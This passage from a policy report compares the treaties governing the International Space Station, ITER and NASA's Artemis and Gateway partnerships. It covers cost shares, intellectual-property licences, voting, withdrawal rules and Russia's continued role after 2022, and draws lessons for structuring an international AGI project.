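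On this reading the partners had a reasonable complaint in 2001, because the administration had proposed the cuts itself, before Congress had refused any funding. The House even wanted to add $275 million for the rescue vehicle, though the final act left that money out. The United States could have replied that a larger request had little chance, because Congress had capped the programme's development costs the year before. A court might have found for either side.

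No court had the power to decide disputes over a redesign. Article 23 gives the partners little more than a right to be heard. A partner planning a significant design change that may affect the others must tell them "at the earliest opportunity". Any partner can ask another for talks between governments, and the other must promptly agree to hold them. If the talks fail, the partners concerned "may submit that issue to an agreed form of dispute resolution", so the United States could prevent arbitration by refusing to agree to it.

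The memorandum's penalty clause did not apply either, because it covers failures to operate hardware or pay running costs and does not mention failures to build it. NASA also did not need an amendment, which would have required ESA's written agreement. It deferred the modules indefinitely, and they remained listed in Article 3.2.

A dissatisfied partner could leave under Article 28, which allows any government to withdraw on "at least one year's prior written notice", after which the partners try to agree on terms. But if Europe and Japan had withdrawn, they would have kept two laboratories designed for the station.

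Canada's terms for leaving are stricter. Because its robotic arm is essential to the station, Canada must ensure that the United States can keep using the arm, and must hand over any drawings, software, tools and spare parts the United States requests. The United States would have to compensate Canada for any hardware it took over. Canada's contribution would have been the hardest to do without, but the treaty removed most of the leverage it gave Canada. The United States would probably ask for a similar clause from an ally that supplied something equally essential to an AGI project.

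### How much leverage the partners had

Barter gave Europe a stronger position than these clauses suggest. Node 2 was part of what ESA was providing to NASA in exchange for the launch of Columbus, and NASA counted its own part of the reduced station as complete only when Node 2 was in place. To save money, NASA had made itself dependent on a European delivery. It had set out in the 1980s to avoid relying on partners for anything critical to building or running the station, but Cline and colleagues observe that by 2002 successive revisions had made several European and Japanese contributions critical.

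It is harder to tell what Europe gained by withholding money. In November 2002, a year after ESA's ministers met, the Bush administration proposed $46 million for Node 3 and a life-support system, to keep a larger crew possible. But American scientists had been pressing for the same thing. That July, the task force that wanted the centrifuge had recommended that NASA stop calling the station a science-driven programme if it built nothing beyond the core. The partners might have got less if no one in Washington had shared their interest. Delay was also expensive for Europe, because much of the money it withheld would have gone to European companies.

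The better evidence that the partners had some power comes from 2006. The Shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA's administrator had indicated that there might not be enough flights left to finish the station. NASA could have saved several flights by not launching the foreign laboratories, but in February 2006 the agency heads agreed on an assembly order that kept the American commitment to deliver the partners' components, according to a White House assessment of the programme. The United States honoured the launches that Europe and Japan were paying for in kind, though the larger crew it had promised to the partners in general came years late.

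Renegotiation helped the other partners most when the United States also wanted something. In the 1990s it wanted Russia in the project, and the other partners used the reopened talks to win the limits on NASA's deciding vote. In 2001 the United States wanted only to spend less, and Japan's plan to renegotiate did not win Japan a larger percentage.

The former negotiators and the lawyers draw different lessons from the redesigns. Cline and colleagues put much of the blame on annual budgets, which led NASA to save money in a single year even when this raised the programme's total cost. Europe and Canada, which approved money for several years at a time, had smaller overruns, although their hardware was also much simpler than NASA's. Cline and colleagues doubt that better drafting could have anticipated the changes, and they advise future partners to agree on a process for handling changes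 and to reassess the risks of relying on one another.

Ferrazzani and Farand, who worked for ESA, are more positive. They credit the agreements with orderly decision-making "without a trace of dispute", which is hard to reconcile with the events of 2001 unless they mean a formal legal dispute. But they acknowledge that the treaty's reference to American leadership lets the United States impose technical and management requirements on the other partners, who then have to pay to meet them.

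## ITER's unequal payments and equal access to results, 1985 to 2026

Europe pays five times as much as any other member to build ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, yet all seven members get the same licences to use the knowledge the project produces. The members also had to agree on who would build which parts, how they would vote, and how much a company would have to reveal about its own methods, and they are less equal on these points.

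### From the 1985 summit to the 2006 agreement

ITER grew out of a November 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *ITER* (Needham, 2011), Europe joined in 1986 and the first reactor design was approved in June 1998. Japan also took part in the design work. The design was expensive, and in 1998 Congress ended funding for American participation. The remaining partners approved a smaller reactor in 2001.

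Europe, Japan, Russia and Canada began negotiating over construction that November. The United States returned and China joined in February 2003, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006). South Korea joined four months later, Canada withdrew at the end of 2003, and India joined at the end of 2005.

The hardest question was where to put the reactor. By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan, and they did not choose Cadarache until June 2005. Japan won favorable terms for giving way because the others needed its consent to the site. Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's payments would justify. Europe and Japan each promised €339 million for joint fusion research in Japan. Europe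 also let Japanese suppliers make some of the parts it had undertaken to provide, worth about 10% of the construction cost. Japan therefore makes about twice as much of the reactor as each of the other small contributors, although it pays the same share.

The seven members signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. It set up the ITER Organization to build and run the reactor.

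### Who pays, and in what

Europe's member is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The table shows what each member pays and the votes it would have under draft rules from April 2006.

| Member | Construction costs | Operating costs | Votes during construction | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5/11 (about 45%) | 34% | 3 | 6 |
| Japan, United States (each) | 1/11 (about 9%) | 13% | 1 | 3 |
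| China, India, South Korea, Russia (each) | 1/11 (about 9%) | 10% | 1 | 2 |

The members' shares are in elevenths because the negotiators included a reserve. They agreed that Europe would pay 50% of the estimated construction cost and the six other members 10% each, which adds up to 110%. The members could use the extra 10% only by unanimous decision. Europe's share of the total is 50/110, or 5/11, and the members used the same fractions to divide the basic cost.

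The ITER Organization's *ITER Members* puts contributions in kind at nine-tenths of the total. To compare a magnet made in Japan with a building in France, the negotiators gave each item a fixed value in a unit based on American prices in January 1989. On this scale, each of the six smaller members owes about $325 million worth of construction. The United States gets credit for $39.6 million of its share, about an eighth, for supplying the central solenoid, a large magnet in the middle of the reactor.

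The credit stays the same whatever the magnet costs to make. If the American supplier charges three times the expected price, the United States pays the difference, and China keeps the saving if a Chinese factory makes a part cheaply. As with the station's barters, members don't have to audit each other, but ITER's total cost is hard to work out.

Members contribute equipment, even though cash would be simpler, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make it. The ITER Organization describes strengthening members' domestic fusion industries as one purpose of participating. A country that sent only money would receive reports and patents, but another country's engineers would gain the experience of building the equipment.

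The drawback is that members duplicate each other's work. The negotiators split the reactor into about 90 packages of work, then divided some of them again. Six members make the superconducting cable for one set of magnets, with shares ranging from 7% for China to 25% for Japan. Europe and Japan each wind about half of the coils. Using a single manufacturer would probably have been cheaper, but most members would not have gained the experience they joined to get.

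Under the draft rules, ownership of a component generally passes to the ITER Organization when it accepts the part from a member. A country that has delivered a magnet then has only its agreed rights in the project, whereas Europe still owns Columbus, its laboratory on the space station. A member that cannot deliver a promised part must agree on a recovery plan with the director-general or pay for the ITER Organization to obtain the part. The station's agreements had no such remedy when NASA postponed the habitation module.

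### How far "full access" reaches

The agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has a long annex on information and intellectual property. The annex's rules depend on where the knowledge came from and what a member wants to do with it.

Knowledge that a member's agency or company produces while working on ITER counts as "generated". Whoever produces it may own it and patent it in any country, but the member must give all the others a free and irrevocable licence to use it for publicly funded fusion research, which they can pass on within their own territories. The member must also license it for commercial fusion, such as a power plant, but can charge for this as long as the terms are at least as good as those it gives anyone else. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages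 members to make deals.

"Background" knowledge is what a company developed before the agreement took effect or outside the project. If a component contains a non-secret background invention that the reactor needs, the other members again get a free licence to use it for public fusion research. Trade secrets are much better protected. The ITER Organization can use them free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor, but the other members get no free licence. The supplier's government only has to make its best efforts to license the secret to them, or to sell them the finished part, for a price.

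| Knowledge | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member | Free licence | Licence, usually for a price | Encouragement only |
| Background, not secret, and needed for the reactor | Free licence | Best efforts to license or supply | Encouragement only |
| Background trade secret needed for the reactor | Best efforts to license or supply, for a price | Best efforts to license or supply | Encouragement only |

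Suppose a Japanese company making magnets for ITER invents a better way to insulate the cable. Japan must tell the other members about the invention and provide details. A public institute in South Korea, which pays 1/11 of ITER's construction cost, can then use the method in a research reactor without paying. Europe pays five times as much as South Korea and has the same right.

If a Korean company wants to use the insulation in a commercial power plant, it needs a licence and will probably have to pay. If it wants to use the method in hospital scanners, Japan can refuse. If the method works only with a resin that the Japanese company had kept secret since before the project, the Korean institute may still need to buy the resin even with the patent licence.

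National law can narrow these rights further. Under Article 20 of the agreement, no member has to transfer equipment or technology "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations". Each government writes its own export laws, so Japan could restrict the insulation without breaking the agreement. The United States would almost certainly want the same clause in an AGI agreement, where the clause could exempt the most valuable technology from sharing.

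US ITER, the American project office, sums up the bargain with the slogan "~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science". This is nearly correct for science. The ITER Organization owns what its staff discover and must license those discoveries to every member free of charge for fusion research. Every member also gets remote access to the reactor's data. The slogan overstates access to technology, because the free licences exclude commercial use and suppliers' trade secrets.

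Under the members' common understanding on operations, each should take part in experiments "in accordance with its relative contributions", though their licences are equal. The reactor can take only so many researchers and experiments a year, so places have to be allocated. An AGI project could likewise allocate computing time in proportion to contributions and give members equal access to research findings.

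Europe loses very little by sharing licences equally. Japan still knows how to insulate a cable after explaining it to South Korea, and a seventh licence takes nothing from the other six members. Japan may lose a commercial advantage, which is probably why the free licences cover only public research. The ITER Organization must also publish its scientific results after a reasonable time, so countries that pay nothing will eventually be able to read them. In return for their contributions, members get earlier access, the licences, a part in the experiments and practice in building the equipment.

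Access is worth much less to a country that cannot use what it receives. A free licence to make a superconducting magnet does not help a country with no suitable factory and no engineers who have built such magnets. Similarly, a copy of an AI model's weights would be little use to an ally without the chips to run it. The annex covers only documented know-how, which leaves out much of what a skilled welder knows. This was a modest problem at ITER because the members already had their own fusion programmes.

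### Votes, the host and withdrawal

The ITER council must agree unanimously on its biggest decisions, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, changes to the cost shares and the admission of new members. A member that pays 9% can therefore block a larger budget as easily as Europe can.

On most other matters the members try to reach consensus and vote if they fail. Under the draft rules, a proposal needs six of the nine votes during construction. Europe has three votes and needs the support of three other members, while the other six can outvote Europe if they all agree. During operation, a proposal needs 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members. Europe, Japan and the United States would together have 12 votes but still need a fourth member. These rules give more weight to those who pay more without letting the largest contributors run the project alone. Nobody has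 a deciding vote like the one NASA's chair has on the space station.

Hosting ITER gives Europe both advantages and obligations. ITER must follow French law on nuclear safety and licensing, and council decisions on those subjects need Europe's agreement. European companies also get a lot of the work, with contracts worth about €3.6 billion by the end of 2015, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). In return, Europe provides the site and pays for large cost increases that result from new French regulations. It also cannot withdraw, although Article 26 of the agreement allows every other member to do so.

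The other members had to wait ten years, until October 2017, to give notice of withdrawal. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and if it leaves after the reactor starts running, it must also help pay for dismantling it. But a departing member keeps the licences it already has. These terms are much stricter than the space station's, which makes sense because the reactor will not work if one country fails to deliver its magnets.

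Both agreements are weak on settling disputes. If Japan and South Korea disagreed about the insulation licence, they would first consult each other. Either could then ask for mediation, with a meeting within 30 days and a recommendation no more than 60 days later. The recommendation would not be binding, and the dispute would go to arbitration only if both countries agreed.

### How the United States paid

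The ban on leaving ITER did not ensure that Congress would fund the US contribution. In December 2007, two months after the agreement took effect, Congress provided $10.7 million for fiscal year 2008, compared with the roughly $160 million the Bush administration had requested. In the late 2010s the United States fell behind on its cash payments to the ITER Organization, although American laboratories and companies continued to build components.

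Unlike the space station treaty, the ITER agreement does not make payments subject to the approval of funds, but Congress still withheld the money. The agreement also has no provision for taking away the votes or licences of a member that pays late. Votes are supposed to reflect contributions, but any change to the voting system must be unanimous, so a member in arrears would have to agree to a reduction in its own voting power.

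ITER could survive these lapses more easily than an American-led project could. The United States owed 1/11 of the construction cost, and the other members could continue work on their own parts, at least until they needed an American part. If Congress cut funding for a US-led AGI project as sharply, the project might stop, even if allies still had equal rights to it.

### Cost, delay and the 2024 schedule

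In 2001 the partners expected construction to cost €5.9 billion in 2008 prices, with Europe paying €2.7 billion of it. In 2010 the EU's governments capped Europe's spending up to 2020 at €6.6 billion, including some related work. Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's contribution, later raised its estimate to €12 billion in 2008 prices, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, reports that EU auditors put the figure at €25.8 billion in October 2025. Inflation probably accounts for part of the last increase.

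Some of this growth came from how the members divided the work. The ITER Organization controlled the design, while the members' agencies paid for the components. If the organisation moved a pipe, Europe might have to change a wall in the reactor building, but its fixed credit for the wall would stay the same. The organisation therefore had little financial reason to stop making changes. Fusion for Energy put its cost overruns at more than €2 billion by December 2015. The reactor building, which had to fit equipment from all seven members, was among the worst cases.

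The European Commission blames the ITER Organization for most of these changes. The Commission is not a neutral judge, because it represents Europe on ITER's council and Europe was paying the bills. However, an independent management assessment in 2013 also found poor leadership at the top of the ITER Organization and recommended replacing the director-general early. The Commission also criticises Europe's own agency, Fusion for Energy. An internal review in 2009 found that the agency lacked industrial expertise, and it had five directors in nine years.

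A new director-general took over in March 2015 with full authority over technical matters. The organisation cut its deputy heads from seven, one for each member, to two. The members also set up a reserve fund to compensate the national agencies when the organisation changes a design, and they finance it according to their construction shares. This puts some of the cost of a change on the organisation that orders it. An AGI project in which one body chose the chips and allies paid for the data centres would need something similar from the start.

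Some of ITER's troubles had causes other than shared control. Many of the components are the first of their kind, and the members adopted the 2010 schedule before the design was ready. The space station's estimated construction cost tripled even though the project had a single leader. ITER's reforms still moved it closer to the station's model by giving one person more power over technical decisions while leaving the members their vetoes over money.

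Delays continued after the reforms. In 2017 the plan was still to switch the reactor on in late 2025 and to begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for full performance, in 2035, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017). The pandemic and repairs to faulty parts then set the work back. Some sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the reaction, had edges that did not match well enough to weld. In June 2024 the ITER Organization proposed starting research in 2034 and using deuterium and tritium from 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion, according to Fusion for Energy's *F4E 2024 Final Accounts* (2025).

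Assembly has since gone well. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine modules almost six months early, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July. They installed the seventh in late November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the remaining two. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions.

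The delays have used up much of the agreement's 35-year term, which ends in October 2042. The last five years are for shutting the reactor down, unless the members and France agree on a shorter period. Without an extension, experiments would normally stop in 2037, two years before the fuel needed for full performance is due. The council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by October 2036. Any member, including those that pay a tenth of the operating costs, could therefore veto the extension and prevent most of the experiments that the reactor was built to perform.

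## Both partnerships after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia, one of the members with that veto, began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Western governments cut most of their scientific ties with Moscow within weeks, but as of December 2026 Russia is still a partner in both ITER and the space station.

### Sanctions, threats and a trade of seats

Four Americans, two Russians and a German were living on the station on the day of the invasion. President Joe Biden announced sanctions that afternoon and said they would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, who then ran the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if the Americans blocked cooperation.

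The sanctions were milder than Biden's speech suggested. New American export rules stopped most high-technology sales to Russia, but officials could still consider licences for space cooperation between governments case by case. Rogozin kept making threats. In March he stopped selling rocket engines to American companies, and in April he said normal relations on the station would return only when the West lifted its sanctions. Daily work on the station hardly changed. On 30 March a Russian Soyuz spacecraft brought the NASA astronaut Mark Vande Hei home with two Russian crewmates, as planned.

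In early July, Roscosmos published photographs of its cosmonauts on the station with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist regions in Ukraine. NASA publicly rebuked Russia for using the station to support the war but took no further action. The agreements seem to have left it no other option.

President Vladimir Putin dismissed Rogozin on 15 July. The same day, NASA announced an agreement with Roscosmos under which an American flies on a Soyuz, a Russian flies on an American spacecraft, and neither side pays the other. This way, if a fault grounds one type of spacecraft or its crew has to leave early, each half of the station still has someone on board who knows how to run it.

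The crews' reliance on both countries became clear soon after the first exchange. In December 2022, the Soyuz that had brought the NASA astronaut Frank Rubio to the station lost its coolant. The crew moved Rubio's seat liner into an American Dragon spacecraft in case they had to evacuate, and Roscosmos sent up an empty Soyuz the following February. Rubio returned to Earth in it after 371 days in space.

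### Which links each side could replace

Thin air at the station's altitude slows it down, so it gradually sinks unless something pushes it back up. In early 2022, Russian engines on the Zvezda module and on docked Progress cargo ships provided most of this push. They also help to steer the station. American gyroscopes, heavy spinning wheels, turn it without using fuel, but they sometimes reach their limit and need thrusters to reset them. American solar panels, in turn, supply much of the electricity that the Russian modules use.

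| Need | Main supplier in February 2022 | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit | Russia | American cargo ships, for part of the work |
| Thrusters to steer and to reset the gyroscopes | Russia | No American system with the same capacity |
| Steering without fuel | United States | Russian thrusters, at a high cost in fuel |
| Extra power for the Russian modules | United States | A new Russian power module, years away |
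| Crew transport | Both | Each side's own spacecraft |
| Bringing the station down safely | Russia, under existing plans | A new American vehicle |

Crew transport was the easiest link to replace, but only because the war began after SpaceX's Dragon started carrying astronauts in 2020. Between the Space Shuttle's retirement in 2011 and Dragon's first crewed flight, NASA could launch astronauts only by buying seats on Soyuz. If Russia had invaded in 2019, Rogozin could have threatened to keep Americans off the station.

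NASA then worked on reducing its other dependencies on Russia. In June 2022, four months after the invasion, an American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit, and Dragon cargo ships have done so since November 2024. NASA had planned to use Russian cargo ships to steer the station into the ocean at the end of its life, but in June 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for the job under a contract worth up to $843 million. Russia had fewer options. It was building a power module but had reserved it for a future station of its own.

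Separating the station's two halves would not have solved the problem for either side. Cables and pipes connect them, the designers never planned for them to fly separately, and each half would still have lacked something it needed. This mutual dependence protected Russia much better than any court could have. The protection was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because NASA has since reduced its dependence on Russia.

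### Russia's announced exit and the extension to 2030

On 26 July 2022, less than two weeks after the seat agreement, the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". He set no departure date, and Russia did not send the written notice that the treaty requires a year before withdrawal. In April 2023, NASA announced that Russia had confirmed it would stay until at least 2028. The other partners had committed to 2030.

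Russia joined them in July 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that Borisov's successor, Dmitry Bakanov, announced the extension hours after a Soyuz carrying two Russians and an American reached the station. A year earlier, Bakanov was still planning to start bringing the station down in 2028. The two countries have also worked out a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030. Галкин's *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года* (2026) reports that NASA confirmed in November that the seat exchange would also continue until 2030.

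The Moscow Times describes recent strain between the agencies over air leaks on the ageing station. Their cooperation has grown very little beyond the station, and Russia had no place in Gateway, the station NASA planned for lunar orbit. The agencies have kept a joint project going to the end of its planned life, which is easier than agreeing to start a new one.

### Russian parts for ITER

When Russia invaded, ITER was still waiting for the top one of the six ring-shaped magnets that will circle its reactor. A shipyard in St Petersburg had made the magnet, which is nine metres across and weighs about 160 tonnes, according to ITER. Europe was responsible for the other five.

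Russia's magnet for ITER left St Petersburg on 1 November 2022 and reached the site in southern France on 10 February 2023. AFP's *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022) called ITER one of the last international science projects that still included Russia. Russian officials treated the shipment as a success for their industry. At the launching ceremony, the head of Russia's ITER office said the country was pressing on despite unprecedented sanctions, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

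European law allowed this. In April 2022 the EU banned public support for Russian bodies that the state owns or controls (Zaharieva, 2026). Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company that oversaw work on the magnet, would fall under the ban. But the regulation exempted cooperation under the ITER agreement by name, along with intergovernmental space programmes. The EU's export controls also let national authorities license sensitive goods for civil nuclear research.

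Russia has much more to supply than one magnet. Its contributions include gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with microwaves, and panels for the reactor's inner wall, according to ITER (2026). Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that Russian companies also make switchgear and the resistors that protect the superconducting magnets by absorbing their energy. Some of the Russian work could already not be removed in 2022, because other members had wound Russian superconducting cable into their own magnets.

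In December 2026 Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, said the project could not go ahead without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking to a Russian state news agency at a conference in St Petersburg, which gave him good reason to be polite. In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, had described Russia's influence to European politicians as "minimised", according to Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*. Neither remark shows how hard Russia would be to replace. Europe was already supplying the other five magnets and could probably have made Russia's too, but starting again would have delayed the project by years.

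### No clause for expelling a member

Some European politicians want Russia out of ITER. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission, the Swedish MEP Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's full membership deeply problematic, but she also thought that excluding any one party would endanger the whole project. Jørgensen replied for the Commission that, legally, a member can leave only by its own choice.

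The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has 29 articles, none of which allows the members to expel or suspend another member. They could amend the agreement to add such a power, but under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only when every party has ratified it, so Russia would have to approve the clause that the others meant to use against it. Ending the agreement also requires every party's consent.

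General treaty law provides another, narrower route. If a state seriously breaches a treaty, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend it from that treaty. But invading Ukraine did not breach the ITER agreement, and Russia was delivering its parts. Even if Russia had stopped delivering them, China and India would have had to join Europe and the United States in agreeing to suspend it.

Members can still use the agreement's exception for national export laws to limit what Russia gets. A government could, for example, withhold a design from Russian laboratories while Russia kept its seat and vote.

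If anything, Russia's position at ITER has become more comfortable. In June 2026, ITER's director-general signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory, to do joint research and train young scientists, according to ITER (2026). Russia's science minister toured the site in July.

The station treaty has no expulsion clause either. This protects smaller partners from being voted out, but it means founding members need to be sure about whom they admit. Governments designing an AGI project would probably want a way to remove a member that gave the technology to an enemy, and US allies would want that power defined narrowly enough that the United States could not use it in an ordinary dispute.

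### ExoMars and the projects that stopped

ESA kept working with Russia on the space station but ended their cooperation on ExoMars, a joint Mars mission due to launch in September 2022. The mission was to carry a European rover, Rosalind Franklin, that would drill for signs of past life. Russia was supplying the rocket, much of the landing craft, and small radioactive heaters to keep the rover warm.

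On 17 March, ESA's member states unanimously suspended the mission, and on 12 July they ended the cooperation. Rogozin responded by telling the cosmonauts on the station to stop working with a new European robotic arm. Putin dismissed him three days later. On 21 July an Italian astronaut and a Russian cosmonaut went on a spacewalk together to prepare the arm for use, so even a direct attempt to extend the dispute to the station had little effect.

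ESA had spent more than €1 billion on ExoMars and knew that ending the partnership with Russia would delay the mission by years. But the rover was still on the ground, and ESA could look for other partners. NASA later agreed to provide a launch, heaters and parts of the braking system, while European companies took on a new lander. The target launch date moved to 2028, six years later than planned.

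Another project stopped when it was already in space. Russia had launched eROSITA, a German-built X-ray telescope, on a Russian spacecraft in 2019. Two days after the invasion, the German team switched it off, with about half of its planned sky surveys complete. Astronomers lost data, but the shutdown put nobody in danger.

The EU also ended Russian participation in its Horizon Europe and Euratom research programmes, and the particle physics laboratory CERN withdrew Russia's observer status (Andersen 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). CERN is a weak comparison with ITER because Russia was never a full member of CERN and could not block decisions there.

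### Why these two survived

The four projects with Russian hardware differed in several ways at once.

| Project | People in danger if work stopped | Hardware already joined | Treaty between governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continued |
| ITER | No | Partly | Yes | Continued |
| ExoMars rover | No | No, still separable | No | ESA left |
| eROSITA | No | Yes | No | Germany switched it off |

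None of four common explanations fully explains why the space station and ITER partnerships with Russia continued. Work with Russia on the ExoMars rover ended despite the money already spent, and work on the eROSITA X-ray telescope stopped even though it was attached to a Russian spacecraft. Crew safety was a powerful reason to keep the station running, but it cannot explain ITER. Low military value may have made it easier to keep working with Russia, but ExoMars and eROSITA had little military value either.

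Treaty form matches survival in every case in the table, but the treaties may be a sign of dependence as much as a cause of survival, because governments tend to write treaties for projects that are large, long and hard to leave. A treaty also doesn't always protect a member. In March 2022, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation founded by treaty, expelled Russia under a clause in its statute. ITER has no such clause, and this probably did matter, because it gave European officials a ready answer when politicians asked them to remove Russia.

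Mutual dependence looks like the best explanation for the survival of the station partnership. Each side would have lost something it needed within weeks or months and could not have replaced in time. This explanation is weaker for ITER, where the losses would have been delays and extra costs. Russia also wanted to stay in both projects, and the American government never tried to force it out of the station. Two surviving partnerships are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

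The events of this period also do not prove that the partners' rights were enforceable, since no tribunal ruled on them. Russia kept the use of its own modules on the station because it had built them and its crews worked in them, so it did not depend on NASA to honour a percentage. Europe's 8.3% of the shared crew time was never in dispute. ITER came closer to a test, because some European politicians wanted Russia out and the rules were an obstacle, but the other members never tried to exclude Russia.

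An ally looking for similar protection in an AGI project would need to supply something the project uses up continuously, as the station uses up fuel. Russia's cargo ships have given it leverage for much longer than its ITER magnet did, because the station needs regular boosts to stay in orbit, whereas the magnet's leverage ended when it was delivered in February 2023.

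## Hardware for astronaut seats in Artemis and the end of Gateway, 2019 to 2026

Partners on the International Space Station earned a percentage of its use. In Artemis, NASA's programme to send astronauts back to the Moon, partners have mostly earned seats for their astronauts. Canada, Europe, Japan and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build hardware, much of it for Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon. In March 2026 NASA stopped work on Gateway while the partners were still building their parts.

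### What each partner offered

President Trump made the Moon a goal of American space policy again in December 2017. In NASA's plan, the Space Launch System rocket sends a crew to lunar orbit in the Orion capsule, and the astronauts then move into a lander built by SpaceX or Blue Origin. On missions after the first landing, crews would have changed vehicles at Gateway. They could also have stayed there for about three months at a time to do research, but Gateway would not have had a permanent crew.

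Canada was the first country to join Gateway, in February 2019, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Convening Artemis International Partners Next Week* (2026). Russia was going to build Gateway's airlock, but the United Arab Emirates took over the job after Russia invaded Ukraine. The table shows the main deals.

| Partner | Contribution | Promised in return | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadarm3, a robotic arm for Gateway | Two seats, one of them on Artemis II | Memorandum between governments |
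| Europe | Service modules for Orion, and two modules for Gateway | Three flights to Gateway | Memorandum between NASA and ESA |
| Japan | Life support and batteries for Gateway | Flights to Gateway, with details left for later | Memorandum between NASA and the Japanese government |
| Japan | A pressurized rover for the Moon's surface | Two landings on the Moon | Separate arrangement |
| United Arab Emirates | An airlock for Gateway | A flight to Gateway | Agreement between NASA and the Emirates' space centre |

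Europe's service modules give Orion its propulsion, electricity, water and oxygen. The first three modules helped pay Europe's share of the space station's running costs. ESA later ordered three more. It described its 2020 memorandum with NASA as a commitment to deliver at least two of them. ESA's two Gateway modules were I-Hab, where crews would live, and ESPRIT, for communications, refuelling and views of the Moon.

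Japan's rover is separate from Gateway. Astronauts could live inside it for long periods without spacesuits, which they cannot do in the open rovers NASA is buying from American companies.

### Weaker promises than on the space station

NASA and its partners treated Gateway as an addition to the space station, which let them reuse most of the 1998 treaty. But they left out the treaty's main funding clauses and Article 9, which gives partners a share of the station's use. Under a memorandum with Japan signed in December 2020, NASA manages Gateway's power and crew time "as a consolidated whole". Japan has a right to use Gateway but no percentage share like its 12.8% on the space station.

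The memorandum does not give Japan a definite number of seats either. NASA must provide crew opportunities "as mutually agreed" under other arrangements, and their timing depends partly on which flights have room. If the partners cannot agree on how to run Gateway, the NASA chair decides almost everything. The chair cannot use this power to change a specific commitment without the consent of the partner that made it, so Japan can block changes to its own duties but not to NASA's.

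Several other clauses left NASA free to change its plans. Each partner promises only "reasonable efforts" to obtain funding, instead of the "best efforts" required on the space station. NASA likewise promises only reasonable efforts to provide its own modules, and the list of modules is "subject to change". ESA's memorandum has the same wording, according to SpaceQ, a Canadian publication that obtained a copy through a freedom of information request.

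Either side can end the Japanese memorandum on Gateway with a year's written notice. If Japan leaves, it must hand over any hardware the programme needs, along with drawings, software, spare parts and whatever else NASA requests. Canada already had a similar duty on the space station. If NASA leaves, it only has to consult Japan and "endeavor to minimize" the harm, perhaps by finding another use for Japan's hardware.

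A country that stays in but changes its contribution has to do even less. Under Article 24.3, it must consult any partner that the change seriously affects and give "appropriate recognition" to the work that partner has already done. Suppose Japan had spent $300 million (an invented figure) on life support for a module that NASA then dropped. Japan could ask for a seat on another mission, and NASA could offer something smaller instead. There is no formula for deciding what is appropriate, and arbitration under the station treaty needs both governments' consent.

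Canada gave its deal an unusually solid legal form. The memorandum took effect in December 2022 and appears in Canada's official treaty series, and Parliament passed the *Civil Lunar Gateway Agreement Implementation Act* (Government of Canada, 2022) to carry it out. The United States also published its memorandum with Europe in its own treaty series, as *Space* (US Department of State, 2020). But Canada's clauses on changed participation and termination are nearly identical to Japan's. An agreement can be binding and still require very little, so an ally negotiating over AGI would gain more from a firm obligation in a less formal document than from a weak one in a treaty.

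### From the budget request to the pause

In its 2026 budget request to Congress, the Trump administration proposed canceling Gateway and replacing Orion and its rocket with commercial vehicles after Artemis III. In May 2025, with cuts expected, Japan's space agency offered to support cheaper lunar missions and adapt its contributions to NASA's preferences, according to the Atlantic Council's *Repurposing NASA's Gateway partnerships in the face of 'Ignition'* (2026).

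Congress rejected the cancellation. That summer, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas added $2.6 billion to a large tax and spending law to fund Gateway in full, plus $4.1 billion for Artemis IV and V. The partners now had American money set aside in law, which they could not get from their memoranda.

On 27 February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, changed Artemis III from a Moon landing to a test in Earth orbit in 2027. The first landing moved to Artemis IV, which NASA hopes to fly in 2028, according to Scientific American. Isaacman did not say what would happen to Gateway. On 18 March, Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, told a scientific conference that the agency was continuing with Gateway and still working on it with its partners.

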